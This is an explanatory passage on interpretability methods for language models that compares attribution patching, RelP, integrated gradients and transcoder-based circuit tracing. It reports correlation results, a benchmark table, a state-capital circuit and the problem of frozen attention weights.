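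Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with actual patching on 100 pairs of prompts. In a typical prompt, Ben and Anna go to a shop, Ben gives a book to someone, and the model should complete the sentence with "Anna". The second prompt swaps the names' roles. For the outputs of the feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also did better across the other seven models, though its advantage was smaller for the outputs of attention layers.

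The frozen coefficients are not the model's derivatives, but they predict its behaviour under patching better because patching makes a large change, while a derivative describes the effect of a tiny one. Suppose a normalisation step computes x/|x|. At x = 3 the output is 1 and the slope is 0. Replacing 3 with −3 changes the output by −2. The gradient predicts no change, while freezing |x| at 3 gives a coefficient of ⅓, which predicts −6/3 = −2. Replacing 3 with 6 doesn't change the output, as the gradient predicts, but the frozen coefficient predicts an increase of 1. Freezing the scale therefore works when a patch changes the direction of a vector more than its length. Swapping two names plausibly does that, but other interventions may not.

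### Testing circuits on the original model

Some researchers use frozen coefficients to find circuits, small sets of components that together produce a behaviour. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, takes this furthest. It freezes the attention patterns and the normalisation scales, but replaces the feed-forward blocks with a transcoder, a separate network trained to imitate them using features that are easier to interpret, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature's influence on a later one is its value times a frozen coefficient, so the method is again a form of gradient times input.

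The transcoder only approximates a model's feed-forward blocks. When the largest version replaced those blocks in an 18-layer model, without any correction, it predicted the same next token as the original model on 50% of the test prompts, which were ones the original got right with less than 80% confidence. To analyze a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add error terms that make up the difference, so every output matches exactly. But the error terms have no inputs in the resulting graph, so nobody can trace their contributions back to the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also warn that an exact match doesn't guarantee the same mechanism, so they changed features in the original model and checked whether the effects agreed with the graph. Across prompts, the effects generally agreed qualitatively, with some deviations.

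Arora and colleagues applied RelP directly to the hidden units of Llama 3.1 8B, without a transcoder. Their main task was subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "have" rather than "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They ranked the units on 300 pairs of sentences and kept only the highest-ranked ones active, setting every other unit to its average value. They tested this in the original model, so errors from freezing could not make the circuit look better than it was. With about 200 units, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the correct verb on new sentences, and it lost nearly all of that preference when those units were removed instead. Integrated gradients needed more units for the same result, even though it used ten backward passes and RelP used one.

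This comparison didn't include the plain gradient, but the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark did. Its circuits are made of larger parts, such as whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks. The scores below measure how much the circuits' behaviour differs from the full model's, averaged over circuits of different sizes, so lower is better.

| Method | Names task | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science, easy | Science, hard | Average |
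|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Plain gradient | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Arora and colleagues describe RelP as the best method on this benchmark, but its average ties with the plain gradient's, and they report the best of several RelP variants. Freezing seems to help most with individual hidden units and with large changes to feed-forward outputs. The plain gradient may be enough for choosing among whole blocks.

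They also traced how the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. They picked 23 of 257 high-scoring units by hand and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activity up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Weakening the Texas group, for example, produced capitals of other states. Scaling the sixth group, which stood for the general idea of a state, did not change the top answer, even though its units had high scores.

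### Why did the model attend there?

The main objection to freezing attention is that it ignores how the attention weights depend on the input. Suppose a model reads "Anna has a red hat. Ben has a blue hat. The colour of Ben's hat is", and an attention head uses the second "Ben" to find the right hat and copies "blue" from there. With the attention weights frozen, "blue" gets credit for the answer, but the second "Ben" gets none through this head, even though replacing it with "Anna" would change the answer to "red". For the same reason, the query's coefficient is zero in the small attention head above.

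Ameisen and colleagues ran into the same problem in practice. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", their model completes the acronym with "DAG". In their graph, the word "National" has almost no influence on this output. They suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, an effect their graphs leave out.

They split the problem in two. The graph shows what information moved between tokens, and a separate analysis of the attention scores can show why. Before the softmax, a score is the product of the query token's vector, a fixed matrix and the other token's vector. If we write each vector as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from each token. The ratio of two attention weights depends only on the difference between their scores, since log(p₁/p₂) = q₁ − q₂. In the small head, this difference is 2 − 1 = 1. The pairs can therefore explain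 exactly why the head gave one token more weight than another. But they explain only one head, and a large model has many heads whose inputs depend on earlier attention.

Another option is to assign some of the credit to the attention weights, for instance by applying the half rule to the product of weights and values. This keeps the total correct at that step, but passing the weights' half back through the softmax requires another rule. An explainer can also compare the ordinary gradient with the frozen one. In the small head, the query has a derivative of 0.197 but a frozen coefficient of 0, which shows that it affects the output only through attention.

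For a question about one particular word, replacing the word and running the original model again is simpler. This takes one forward pass, and the attention weights can change. In the hat example, rerunning the model with "Anna" would show directly that the answer depends on the name.
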